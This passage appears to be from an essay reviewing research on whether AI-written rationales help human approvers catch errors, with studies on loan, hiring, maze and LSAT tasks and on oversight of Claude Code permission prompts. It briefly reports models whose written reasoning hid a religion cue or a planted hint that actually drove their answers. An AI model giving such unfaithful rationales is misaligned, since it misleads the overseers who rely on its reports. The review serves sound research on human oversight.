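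*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. That average covers many kinds of explanation and task, and it can hide opposite effects on right and wrong advice, as the average in the prescribing experiment nearly did. The result is good evidence that adding an explanation doesn't reliably improve decisions, but it can't show how a written rationale affects the mistakes an approver lets through.

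*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested short written reasons in a prototype that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when the forecast shows too many staff. Nurses and shift planners could accept or decline each suggestion. They rated the explanations positively and found the advice more useful with them, but here too the explanations had no significant effect on whether they accepted it. The explanations also had no significant effect on how confident they were.

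These explanations differed from the ones at MIT Solve. A fixed set of rules generated the suggestions by trying to reduce a penalty for wrong staffing levels and broken scheduling rules. Each explanation named the part of the penalty that the change reduced most, such as "reduction of overstaffing", so it was tied to the calculation that produced the suggestion, unlike an argument that a language model composes. The explanations were also very short, and the screen already marked overstaffed days and listed rule violations, so planners may have learned little from them.

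The participants also wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud as they worked, which may have made them more deliberate than they would be on a busy ward. The lack of a significant effect doesn't rule one out, and the acceptance rate alone can't show whether planners became better or worse at choosing which suggestions to accept. The result does show that people can like explanations without following the advice more often.

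### Which reasons the explanation mentions

An explanation can also change what people suspect. A team led by Maria De-Arteaga at the University of Texas at Austin had an AI system predict from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants could override the predictions. Some saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, and others saw ones that highlighted words related to gender.

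People overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds*. Those who saw words relevant to the job often assumed the AI had no gender bias and were less likely to override it. Yet the overrides prompted by gender words were no more accurate than the others, and neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than no explanation did.

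Highlighted words are not a written rationale, but the result is directly relevant to rationales that omit a factor in the decision. In the loan experiment described earlier, a sentence about religion changed a model's decision, while its reasoning discussed only debt. If approvers take a list of respectable reasons as a sign that nothing improper influenced the decision, such a rationale both omits the bias and gives them a reason not to look for it.

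Mentioning the sensitive factor isn't enough to fix this. A word related to gender can appear in a biography that the AI classified correctly, and a participant who overrides that prediction introduces an error. To use the explanation well, participants would have to know whether gender had pushed the prediction toward the wrong answer, and they can't tell that from a highlighted word.

Explanations designed to reveal unfairness may do better, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) argues for parole decisions. The study used simulated recommendations and explanations to control the size and direction of the bias. The paper acknowledges that this limits how far the findings apply to real AI systems.

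### When people should follow the AI more often

Extra compliance, which most of these studies treat as a danger, can be an improvement if people are rejecting good advice, and a hiring experiment in Ghana suggests that they sometimes reject a great deal of it. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) worked with a non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in poor rural schools. Applicants answered six essay questions, and those who scored at least 18 out of 30 went on to a day of interviews and exercises.

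The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to one of three procedures. In the first, staff and former teaching fellows graded the essays by themselves. In the second, they graded the essays and then saw GPT-4's grade before settling on a final one. In the third, only GPT-4's grade counted. Different people ran the interview day, and they didn't know which procedure each candidate had gone through. The table gives the estimated share of all applicants who reached each stage.

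| Who graded the essays | Invited | Attended | Received an offer | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 28% | 21% | 15% |
| People with AI advice | 65% | 33% | 26% | 17% |
| AI | 89% | 47% | 38% | 26% |

When the AI graded alone, the organisation hired 73 per cent more of the applicants than when people graded alone. Giving human graders AI advice brought no statistically significant improvement at any of these stages.

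The AI graded more generously and passed far more applicants, which could explain the result even if its judgement was no better. But the extra candidates did not lower the standard. About 81 per cent of the candidates who attended after AI grading received an offer, compared with 73 per cent after human grading. Among roughly the top 30 applicants under each procedure, including ties, 57 per cent of the AI's choices received offers, compared with 31 per cent of the human graders'. The AI's grades also predicted performance on the day better than the human grades did.

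When a human grader's first grade differed from the AI's, the final grade still differed 80.6 per cent of the time. Awuah and colleagues count all of these as overrides, even when the grader moved partway towards the AI's grade, but graders changed their grade at all in only 28.5 per cent of disagreements. They were especially reluctant to raise a grade, overriding the AI in 87 per cent of cases when its grade was higher than theirs and in 45 per cent when it was lower.

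Two people grading the same answer independently gave the same grade only 44 per cent of the time. Much of the graders' disagreement with the AI may therefore have reflected the ordinary inconsistency of individual grading rather than insight into the applicant.

For half of the applications with AI advice, graders also saw a rationale that explained the grade and why the next grade up or down would have been wrong. The rationale made graders follow the AI more often, but only for answers that applicants had written without a language model. Detection software classed about 45 per cent of the answers as written by a language model. Graders gave these answers lower grades than the AI did, although the organisation's criteria didn't mention how applicants produced the text. Awuah and colleagues speculate that the rationale made it obvious that the AI had ignored the use of a language model,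 so graders who recognised a machine-written answer disregarded the explanation.

The graders read the rationale critically in those cases, since they noticed a consideration it left out. They may or may not have been right to hold that consideration against the applicant, because it might indicate low motivation or only that the applicant had used a widely available tool.

The hiring comparison combines applications graded with and without rationales, so it doesn't show that rationales led to better hires. Following the AI more closely would probably have helped, though, because the AI was better at this stage of selection. The greater risk here was that graders would rely on the AI too little, so even a rationale that only reassured them could have been useful.

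This argument needs evidence about the recommendations that people would have rejected without a rationale, not just about the AI's overall accuracy. In the prescribing experiment, explanations produced about 46 additional correct decisions for every 13 they made wrong. At MIT Solve, they mostly persuaded people to agree with rejections that three-quarters of people without AI advice would not have made, and the accounts of the experiment give no sign that this improved the selection. A bank would need to know which case it resembles. It could have someone fully investigate a random sample of the files that its officers reject when they see only the recommendation but approve when they also see a rationale.

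## Why approvers accept a rationale without checking it

Lane and colleagues suspected that screeners at MIT Solve relied on rationales instead of checking for themselves, but couldn't tell from mouse clicks whether they did, or why. Relying on a rationale may partly be a sensible way to save time, since most recommendations are right. Psychologists and economists have proposed other reasons, which could apply even when checking takes a minute and a mistake would be serious.

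### "Because I have to make copies"

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes the best-known experiment on empty reasons. An experimenter approached 120 people at a photocopier in a New York university library, just before they paid for their copies, and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard "because I'm in a rush", and a third group heard "because I have to make copies". The last version sounds like a reason but adds nothing, since everyone who uses a copier has to make copies. The researchers called this *placebic* information.

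An empty reason should work no better than none if people attend to what they hear, but as well as a real one if they have a habit of granting favours that come with a reason. The favour counted as small when the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large when the experimenter had more.

| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
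| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people start to weigh the reason once a request takes some effort to grant.

The loan officer's equivalent would be "Decline, because the applicant does not meet the criteria for approval." A favour at the copier counted as small if it barely inconvenienced the person being asked. Approving a wrong "decline" may badly hurt the applicant but hardly inconveniences the officer, so by this account he might accept the empty rationale.

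The evidence is thin, however. Each of the small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, Gelman (2024) calculates that the gap of 33 percentage points between no reason and an empty one has a standard error of 14 points, so it is only just statistically significant. The evidence that empty reasons help more with small favours than with large ones is weaker still, with a difference of 33 points and a standard error of 19. He also complains that popular accounts leave out the limit to small favours. With both sizes of favour combined, 37.5 per cent of people agreed without a reason, 50 per cent with an empty reason and 62.5 per cent with a real one.

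A partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result. People at copying machines were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt really sick, so they must have taken in the reason. Folkes used different wording from the original. Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much more modest claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

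Langer and colleagues also tested written requests, which are closer to a rationale on a screen. They posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 doctors and 40 people from the Manhattan telephone directory. Doctors returned it 55 per cent of the time when the covering letter took a familiar form, such as a signed polite request, and 32 per cent when it mixed the usual forms. The other recipients showed no such pattern. The researchers suggested that different people are used to different kinds of letter, but they proposed this after seeing the results.

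### Empty explanations from software

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a prototype that made nutrition recommendations. One group saw no explanations, one saw real ones and one saw empty ones. The empty explanations seemed to inspire about as much trust as the real ones. But with an average of ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference, and it measured trust rather than approvals.

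Other tests have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Poyiadzi et al., 2025) describes one in which empty explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often than no explanation did. In another, empty explanations increased trust when participants believed they came from a person but not when they believed they came from a machine. Similarly, in research on content moderation, empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. A rationale from a language model comes from a machine but reads as if a colleague had written it, so it isn't obvious which of these results would apply.

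Explanations that make no sense to people can lower their opinion of an AI system. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations meant little to a human reader. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested three classifiers of very different accuracy and found that adding an explanation never raised reported trust. Explanations lowered trust in the best classifier. They lowered trust in the middling one significantly only when they poorly matched how the classifier worked. People did not trust the worst classifier, whatever explanation they saw.

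Readers may notice irrelevant explanations more easily than uninformative ones, which would reconcile these findings. A highlighted word with no connection to the answer is visibly wrong, whereas "the applicant does not meet the criteria" is true but uninformative. But this doesn't account for an experiment in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, in which Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some were given *bogus* explanations, the paper's term for explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than with none.

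An experimenter could measure how much the mere presence of a reason contributes by adding a group that sees an empty rationale. Lane and colleagues had no such group at MIT Solve, but their results are evidence against the idea that presence alone is enough. Rationales clearly raised agreement only when the AI rejected a proposal on a criterion that called for judgement. If any text were enough, agreement should also have risen for rejections on factual criteria, where it still had room to rise.

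### Longer explanations make readers surer

A language model's rationale usually consists of several well-formed sentences about the case, and a reader who can't assess the content may judge the rationale by how well it is written.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Each participant read a question and a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some questions were trivia, and others were multiple-choice questions ranging from high school to professional exam level. The researchers expected most participants to lack the expertise for the multiple-choice questions and so to depend largely on the explanation.

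The researchers could compare these estimates with the model's own. A language model choosing among four options computes a probability for each, and these probabilities match the actual chance of being right reasonably well. In the researchers' hypothetical example, the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 46 per cent, while a person who reads the explanation gives it 95 per cent. They call this difference the *calibration gap*. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well the model's probabilities and people's estimates separate right answers from wrong ones.

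People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. For the multiple-choice questions, the extra length couldn't have improved the answer, because the model chose it first and explained it in response to a separate prompt.

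Length can be a useful cue when a person writes the rationale. A colleague who writes a full page about an applicant has probably read the file, because someone who knows little will run out of things to say. But a language model can write a page about a wrong answer as easily as about a right one. In Chen and colleagues' planted-cue test, reasoning that concealed a hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it. If extra length reassures the loan officer equally about right and wrong recommendations, he will approve more of both, although nobody chose the wording to persuade him.

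The overestimates partly reflect how Steyvers and colleagues picked the questions. They chose questions roughly evenly across levels of model confidence, so the models answered only 50 to 63 per cent correctly. People used to better answers from such systems would guess too high. The effect of length doesn't depend on this choice, because it comes from comparing longer explanations with shorter ones. However, the researchers didn't compare fluent explanations with clumsy ones, so their evidence on fluency is indirect. Their models, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are also several generations old.

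People did respond to expressions of doubt. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's own confidence, so that uncertain answers came with uncertain explanations, both gaps narrowed. A bank could do the same only if its model's confidence reliably predicted its accuracy on loans.

### Reasons people would rather not see

An approver may also have a motive for not examining a recommendation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real loans of $10,000. An AI system rated one of two unemployed borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants chose whether to see these ratings and whether to see an explanation of how the system reached them.

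Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others received a dollar if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's summary, *Preference for explainable AI*. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), was to recruit 2,500 people and split them evenly between the two kinds of bonus. It also included several explanations. One described only vaguely how such a system works, while others used SHAP values to show which details had raised the borrower's risk. Some of these covered only financial details, and others also included race and gender.

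*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than the others to see the ratings, but according to Altiorem's summary they avoided the explanation 8.8 percentage points more often. This gap was largest when the instructions suggested that race and gender might play a part. It almost disappeared when Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, such as whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even.

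Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Participants profited from following the AI, so an explanation that revealed discrimination would have put them in an awkward position. Those who learned that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. Those who didn't look could follow the recommendation and collect the bonus with a clearer conscience. When other participants could reduce the bonus of someone who had followed a biased recommendation, they took 51 per cent more from those who had chosen not to learn about the bias.

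The bonus explains only a small part of the avoidance. If 45 per cent of all participants opened the explanation and the two groups differed by about nine points, then roughly half of the people with a fixed bonus also skipped it, though they had no financial reason to. Some may have been in a hurry or seen no use for the explanation.

In a second experiment, Chan removed the question of fairness and found that people misjudge when an explanation would be useful. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that the AI had labelled high risk. The borrower had a two-year gap in employment, and participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label. They were then told for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate.

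This should have made the explanation more valuable, because only it could tell participants whether the gap was the reason for the label. If it was, they now knew that the AI had misread the gap and could discount the label. Otherwise, the label still stood. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when Chan walked them through the logic.

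The loan officer could make the same mistake. If he knows that the applicant has repaid her car loan, he may feel that he needs the rationale less. But he has more reason to read it, because he could use it to check whether the recommendation depended on that debt.

Chan's participants had to ask for an explanation, whereas a loan officer sees the rationale automatically. But if his pay depends on repayment, a rationale about the applicant's debt may let him avoid asking whether discrimination influenced the recommendation. Chan didn't test this. The stakes for participants were also very small. Avoiding the explanation wasn't a mistake by the lender's standard of profit, so the experiment is better evidence about why approvers miss discrimination than about why they miss errors in general.

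### Attention after fifty prompts

People who use coding agents may have to approve recommendations all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these permission prompts, and that 62 per cent of users have either switched to a mode that bypasses them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

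Anthropic was arguing for automated review, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions instead of the user. The company interprets the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many people approve commands without checking them. But a careful user would approve the same share if 97 per cent of the commands were harmless, and Anthropic concedes that most of them probably are harmless.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything out of habit. A plan lays out what the agent intends to do, and plans come up much less often than requests to run a command, so people may have more attention for each one. But a rejection may reflect preference as well as scrutiny. A user can find nothing wrong with a plan and still want the work done another way, whereas few people have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder.

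An experiment gives firmer evidence, because the right response was known. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped it. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

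The testers were working on somebody else's code in an environment where a bad command couldn't harm them, so they may have been less careful than they would be on their own projects. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent could partly reflect which testers got that far, since those who approve every prompt immediately will get through 50 sooner than those who read them.

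Even if the fall is real, it could mean two things. Suppose that early in the session testers reject 3 per cent of safe commands, the same percentage that ordinary users reject of all prompts. Because testers stop 17 per cent of dangerous commands, their d′, which measures how well they tell dangerous commands from safe ones, would be 0.93.

- If they later reject only 0.5 per cent of safe commands, d′ is still 0.93. They can tell safe from dangerous as well as before, but need more doubt before they refuse.
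- If they still reject 3 per cent of safe commands, d′ drops to 0.24. They have almost lost the ability to tell the two apart.

The first case could be a reasonable response to experience, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has grounds to expect the next one to be harmless. The second looks more like tiredness. Anthropic's figures are not enough to tell the two apart without the share of safe commands that testers rejected.

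The experiment also can't show what effect a rationale had, because it didn't vary the reasons between groups of testers. A sentence explaining why the agent proposed the command might have alerted them to the danger, or they might have skipped it as well.

### Does the laboratory produce the carelessness?

If attention fades over a long run of decisions, experiments that use long runs may exaggerate how careless approvers are. Zhang, Tong and colleagues raised this objection in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* after noticing that well-known studies of overreliance gave each participant between 20 and 50 tasks. Many real approvers make only a few decisions at a time.

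To test the idea, they asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from a list of five. Participants saw an AI system's prediction above each biography, and some also saw an explanation that highlighted words in the text. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five and put exactly one wrong prediction in each block so they could track overreliance across the series. Some participants did all ten blocks in one session, while others waited at least an hour between blocks.

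The figures below come from the straight lines that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their results.

| Wrong predictions accepted | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| One session, no explanation | 47% | 60% |
| One session, with explanation | 47% | 60% |
| Short sessions, no explanation | 56% | 51% |
| Short sessions, with explanation | 58% | 71% |

In three of the four groups, people accepted more wrong predictions as they went on. They also sped up. In the single session without explanations, the fitted time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. This supports the first half of the objection, that people put less effort into later tasks.

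The results were less clear for the second half of the hypothesis, that shorter sessions would help. On average, people in the short sessions overrelied more than people who did everything at once. In the short sessions, overreliance fell slightly among people who saw no explanations and rose among those who did, which would be worrying if it held up. But each group had only about a dozen people, and the researchers urge caution about this difference. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have refreshed them. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a long series of tasks causes overreliance or whether people come to trust an AI system over time however the tasks are arranged.

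The objection has limited force against the main experiments on written rationales, because participants made fairly short series of decisions, about 13 each at MIT Solve and 15 each for the medical students in the prescribing experiment. Within each experiment, the groups with and without rationales also had similar amounts of work, so fatigue could explain the difference between them only if it affected people with rationales more. The last row of the table is some evidence of this but doesn't establish it.

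The objection has more force against Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which each participant judged 50 product reviews. Whether a series that long is unrealistic depends on the job. A loan officer who sees six files a day is probably more alert than someone on the fiftieth review in an online study. But Anthropic says Claude Code users make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so for them a short experiment would be misleading.

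## When a rationale helps an approver catch an error

Even a rested approver may skip a check that takes too long for what it is likely to reveal. A rationale could help by making the check quicker. A rationale is *verifiable* if the approver can check its claims against the case with less effort than it would take to decide the case alone. Experiments with mazes and logic questions suggest that verifiable rationales help people catch errors, though under conditions that many real decisions don't meet.

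### When a check is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that overreliance is partly a choice. A person who sees a recommendation can accept it, work out the answer alone, or use the explanation to check it. They propose, drawing on behavioural economics, that people weigh the effort each option takes against what they stand to gain, mostly without being aware of it.

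A simple version of this model fits on one line. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *L* what a wrong approval costs the approver, and *C* the cost of a check that would reveal any error. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and the loan officer would put in an extra hour of work to avoid one wrong approval. A check is then worth up to 0.20 × 60 = 12 minutes to him. What a rationale changes depends on how long the file takes to assess without it:

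| Assessing the file alone | Checking the rationale | Without a rationale | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | He checks | He checks |
| 20 minutes | 15 minutes | He accepts unchecked | He accepts unchecked |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | He accepts unchecked | He checks |

The rationale makes a difference only in the last row. In the middle row, it saves him five minutes over starting from scratch, but accepting the recommendation is still easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit because following the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In a reading comprehension test, for example, checking an argument about the passage may take as long as answering from the passage.

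By the same formula, the officer would check less as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a check is worth only three minutes to him, so he would skip even the five-minute check.

### Following a path through a maze

To test the model, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 online participants solve mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and only one was connected to the start. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

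The mazes had 10, 25 or 50 squares to a side. Bigger mazes take much longer to solve, but checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall remains fairly easy.

| Study | New participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Highlighted path or suggestion only | The path reduced overreliance on large mazes, with no clear effect on small or medium ones |
| 2 | 170 | Path written out in words | More overreliance than with a highlighted path on medium and large mazes |
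| 3 | 31 | Path that stopped or changed colour at the wall | Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion when the path changed colour |
| 4 | 114 | One cent or 50 cents per right answer | Less overreliance with the larger reward |
| 5 | 76 | Pay that people would give up for an explanation | People gave up more on medium mazes than small ones, and more for highlighted paths than written ones |

The second study matters most for written rationales. The written paths listed every step, as in "left, up, right, up", so they contained the same information as the highlighted paths. But readers had to trace each step on the maze themselves, and overreliance was no lower than with the suggestion alone, whatever the size of the maze. It was no higher either, which is evidence against the idea that every explanation reassures people.

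In the third study, 15 people saw paths that turned blue after crossing a wall. Each person got three wrong suggestions, about 45 in total, and nobody accepted any of them. This shows that people reject a recommendation when they can see it is wrong. A bank couldn't easily copy the design, though, because software that can mark where its own argument fails has already found the error and doesn't need to make the recommendation.

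The fifth study measured how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice until the participant was about equally happy with either option. Participants accepted lower pay to get the kinds of explanation that had reduced overreliance most, as the model predicts.

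Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their maze task was a low-stakes puzzle some participants enjoyed, and that they deliberately used perfect explanations. Every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault. But a language model's argument for a wrong "decline" might contain no false statements, only poor judgement about which facts matter.

### What there is to verify

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation. They compare the maze with mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long search to decide whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring one connection at a time.

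Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation and whether people working with the AI did better than either alone. In all five results where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better. None of the other 24 showed a clear benefit from the explanation. In three of them, people working with the AI also did better than either alone, but they did so without explanations too. Because Fok and Weld were sorting published studies, knowing the results could have influenced which explanations they counted as allowing verification.

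Some rationales also let an approver confirm a recommendation but not refute it. Suppose an AI is asked whether a maze has an exit, and it answers yes and draws a path. If the path is valid, the answer is right. If the path crosses a wall, the argument fails, but another path might exist. Similarly, if a loan officer finds a mistake in one reason for declining an applicant, the applicant might still be a bad risk for another reason.

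Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They expect that showing a path to the recommended exit would help little, since a person would still have to measure the distance to the other two, but that showing the shortest path to all three would help a great deal. Most rationales are like the single path. The three sentences on the officer's screen give the case for "decline", and he has to work out the case for lending himself.

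Explanations that only show what influenced the AI can also mislead an approver, who may accept a bad decision because the AI's reason is credible or reject a sound recommendation because the reason is bad. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. For instance, a list of a large model's numerical weights would be faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer.

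Some recommendations can't be fully verified by anyone. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications where one borrower repays and the other defaults. A loan officer can verify that an applicant's debt ratio exceeds the bank's limit, and therefore that the bank's rule excludes her, but not that she would have defaulted.

### Logic questions with a comment on every answer

Cohen and colleagues found little support for written explanations in their experiments with the RAVEN puzzles, but they found a large benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. These questions ask, for instance, which of four statements would weaken a short argument. They divided 80 people into four groups of 20 and gave each person ten questions, six of which the AI answered correctly.

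| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement with right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (recommendation-only) | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the language model's explanations, people accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. If the explanations had only made people more willing to agree, they should have corrected fewer wrong answers. Their accuracy was also 12.5 percentage points higher than the AI's own 60 per cent, so their judgment improved on the AI's answers.

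Even so, the group with these explanations corrected only 38 of the 80 wrong AI answers it faced, compared with 22 of 80 in the recommendation-only group. That is a real improvement, but an approval process that misses more than half of the errors is a weak safeguard. The groups were also small, and the participants were answering ten test questions with nothing else at stake.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference from the RAVEN puzzles to the form of the explanation. The reader has to turn a sentence about a grid of shapes back into a picture before comparing it with the puzzle, much as readers had to trace the written paths on the maze. An LSAT question is already an argument in words, so the reader can compare the explanation with it directly.

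The way the researchers produced the explanations may have mattered as much. They asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, including how the option related to the argument, and showed participants the unedited text. Participants could therefore compare the options, as in the maze with a path to each exit. When the recommended answer was wrong, the comment on the right answer could have given them a reason to switch.

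The two experiments also used different AI models and different numbers of answer options, so we can't tell which difference produced the benefit. They also don't show that every written argument about logic will help. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' earlier study, in which explanations had brought no measurable improvement. In the new experiment, people did significantly better with the language model's explanations than with the expert ones. Fok and Weld had classed the earlier study's explanations as not enabling verification.

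The probabilities did little to improve accuracy on the LSAT questions, although people shown them had the highest error recovery on the RAVEN puzzles. ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not it was right, so the numbers gave people little warning of errors. The text gave LSAT participants better grounds for doubting an answer.

### Laborious cases and unclear cases

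In the maze experiments, explanations helped on the hardest task. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to match short biographies to one of five professions with the help of an AI's prediction, the same kind of task as in the experiment on session length. About half also saw highlighted words.

The researchers measured how hard each biography was by how much people disagreed about it without AI help. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

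difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The 0.2 is the smallest share that the most popular of five answers can have. The difficulty is 0.10 if 92 per cent of people agree and 0.66 if 47 per cent agree, which were roughly the extremes among the 14 biographies that the AI got wrong.

People accepted more wrong predictions as the biographies got harder. On the easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than those who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted slightly more. The shrinking was statistically significant, but the reversal was only a trend. When Zhang and colleagues compared each group with its own decisions made without AI, the groups did not differ significantly at any level of difficulty. The explanations were also highlighted words, which are harder to use as an argument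 than a few sentences of reasons.

The maze and biography results are compatible because they involve different kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes a lot of work to solve, but it has one definite answer, and anyone can recognise a valid path on sight. A biography that could describe either a physician or a surgeon takes no longer to read than a clear one, but both answers seem plausible, and highlighting "patients" and "hospital" doesn't help the reader choose between them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to verify the AI against.

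Loan files can be hard to search or hard to judge. A 60-page file might contain one payslip that puts the applicant over the limit, and a rationale that directs the officer to that page saves him most of the search. A four-page file might describe a self-employed applicant with irregular earnings, good savings and one missed payment. The officer can confirm every fact in that file's rationale within minutes and still not know whether to lend.

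An approver most needs help with cases he can't judge himself, but he may also be unable to judge the rationale in those cases, which is a problem for anyone who relies on approvers as a safeguard. Zhang and colleagues see more promise in easy, high-volume decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation, where explanations could help supervisors notice a machine's mistakes.

People who can't find an answer may still be able to recognise one. Fok and Weld draw on research into how groups solve problems. For one member to convince the others of a right answer, the others must know enough to recognise it. A rationale should therefore be most useful to an approver who knows enough to follow the argument but lacks the time or insight to come up with it.

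Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, provide some evidence for this. They asked 19 undergraduates, who had passed a maths placement test, to judge whether a model's answers to competition problems were right. The students judged 83.6 per cent correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the model's working. With so few students, the difference is too small to show that the working did harm, but the working didn't help these students, who could largely do without it. Three language models did the same task. When they had to respond at once, they were right 55.0 per cent of the time without the working and 84.8 per cent with it. When they could first reason through the problem themselves, they were right 85.0 per cent of the time without the working, so for them the working was a substitute for their own reasoning.

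The errors that more accurate models still make may be harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on maths and general knowledge, with language models as judges. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a model can't do well just because it is usually right and the judges agree with it. It also gives equal weight to answers the judges had assessed correctly before seeing any justification and those they had assessed incorrectly. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because judges were worse at spotting their wrong answers. Human approvers might do better or worse than these judges, but a bank shouldn't assume that a more accurate model will also write rationales that expose its mistakes.

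### A payslip or an "overall risk profile"

Suppose the loan officer receives one of two rationales for the same wrong recommendation:

- "Decline. The April payslip shows income of €2,400, and monthly debt payments of €1,032 are 43 per cent of that. The limit is 40 per cent."
- "Decline. The applicant's overall risk profile falls outside the range that the bank considers acceptable."

The first rationale lets him check the April payslip, which takes two minutes. The payslip shows €2,700, whereas the system used a figure from an older one. The payments are therefore 38 per cent of her income, which is below the limit, so the stated reason for declining no longer holds. The second rationale may be based on the same error, but it gives him nothing to look up. He would have to spend 20 minutes assessing the whole file to test it, as he would if the screen showed only the recommendation.

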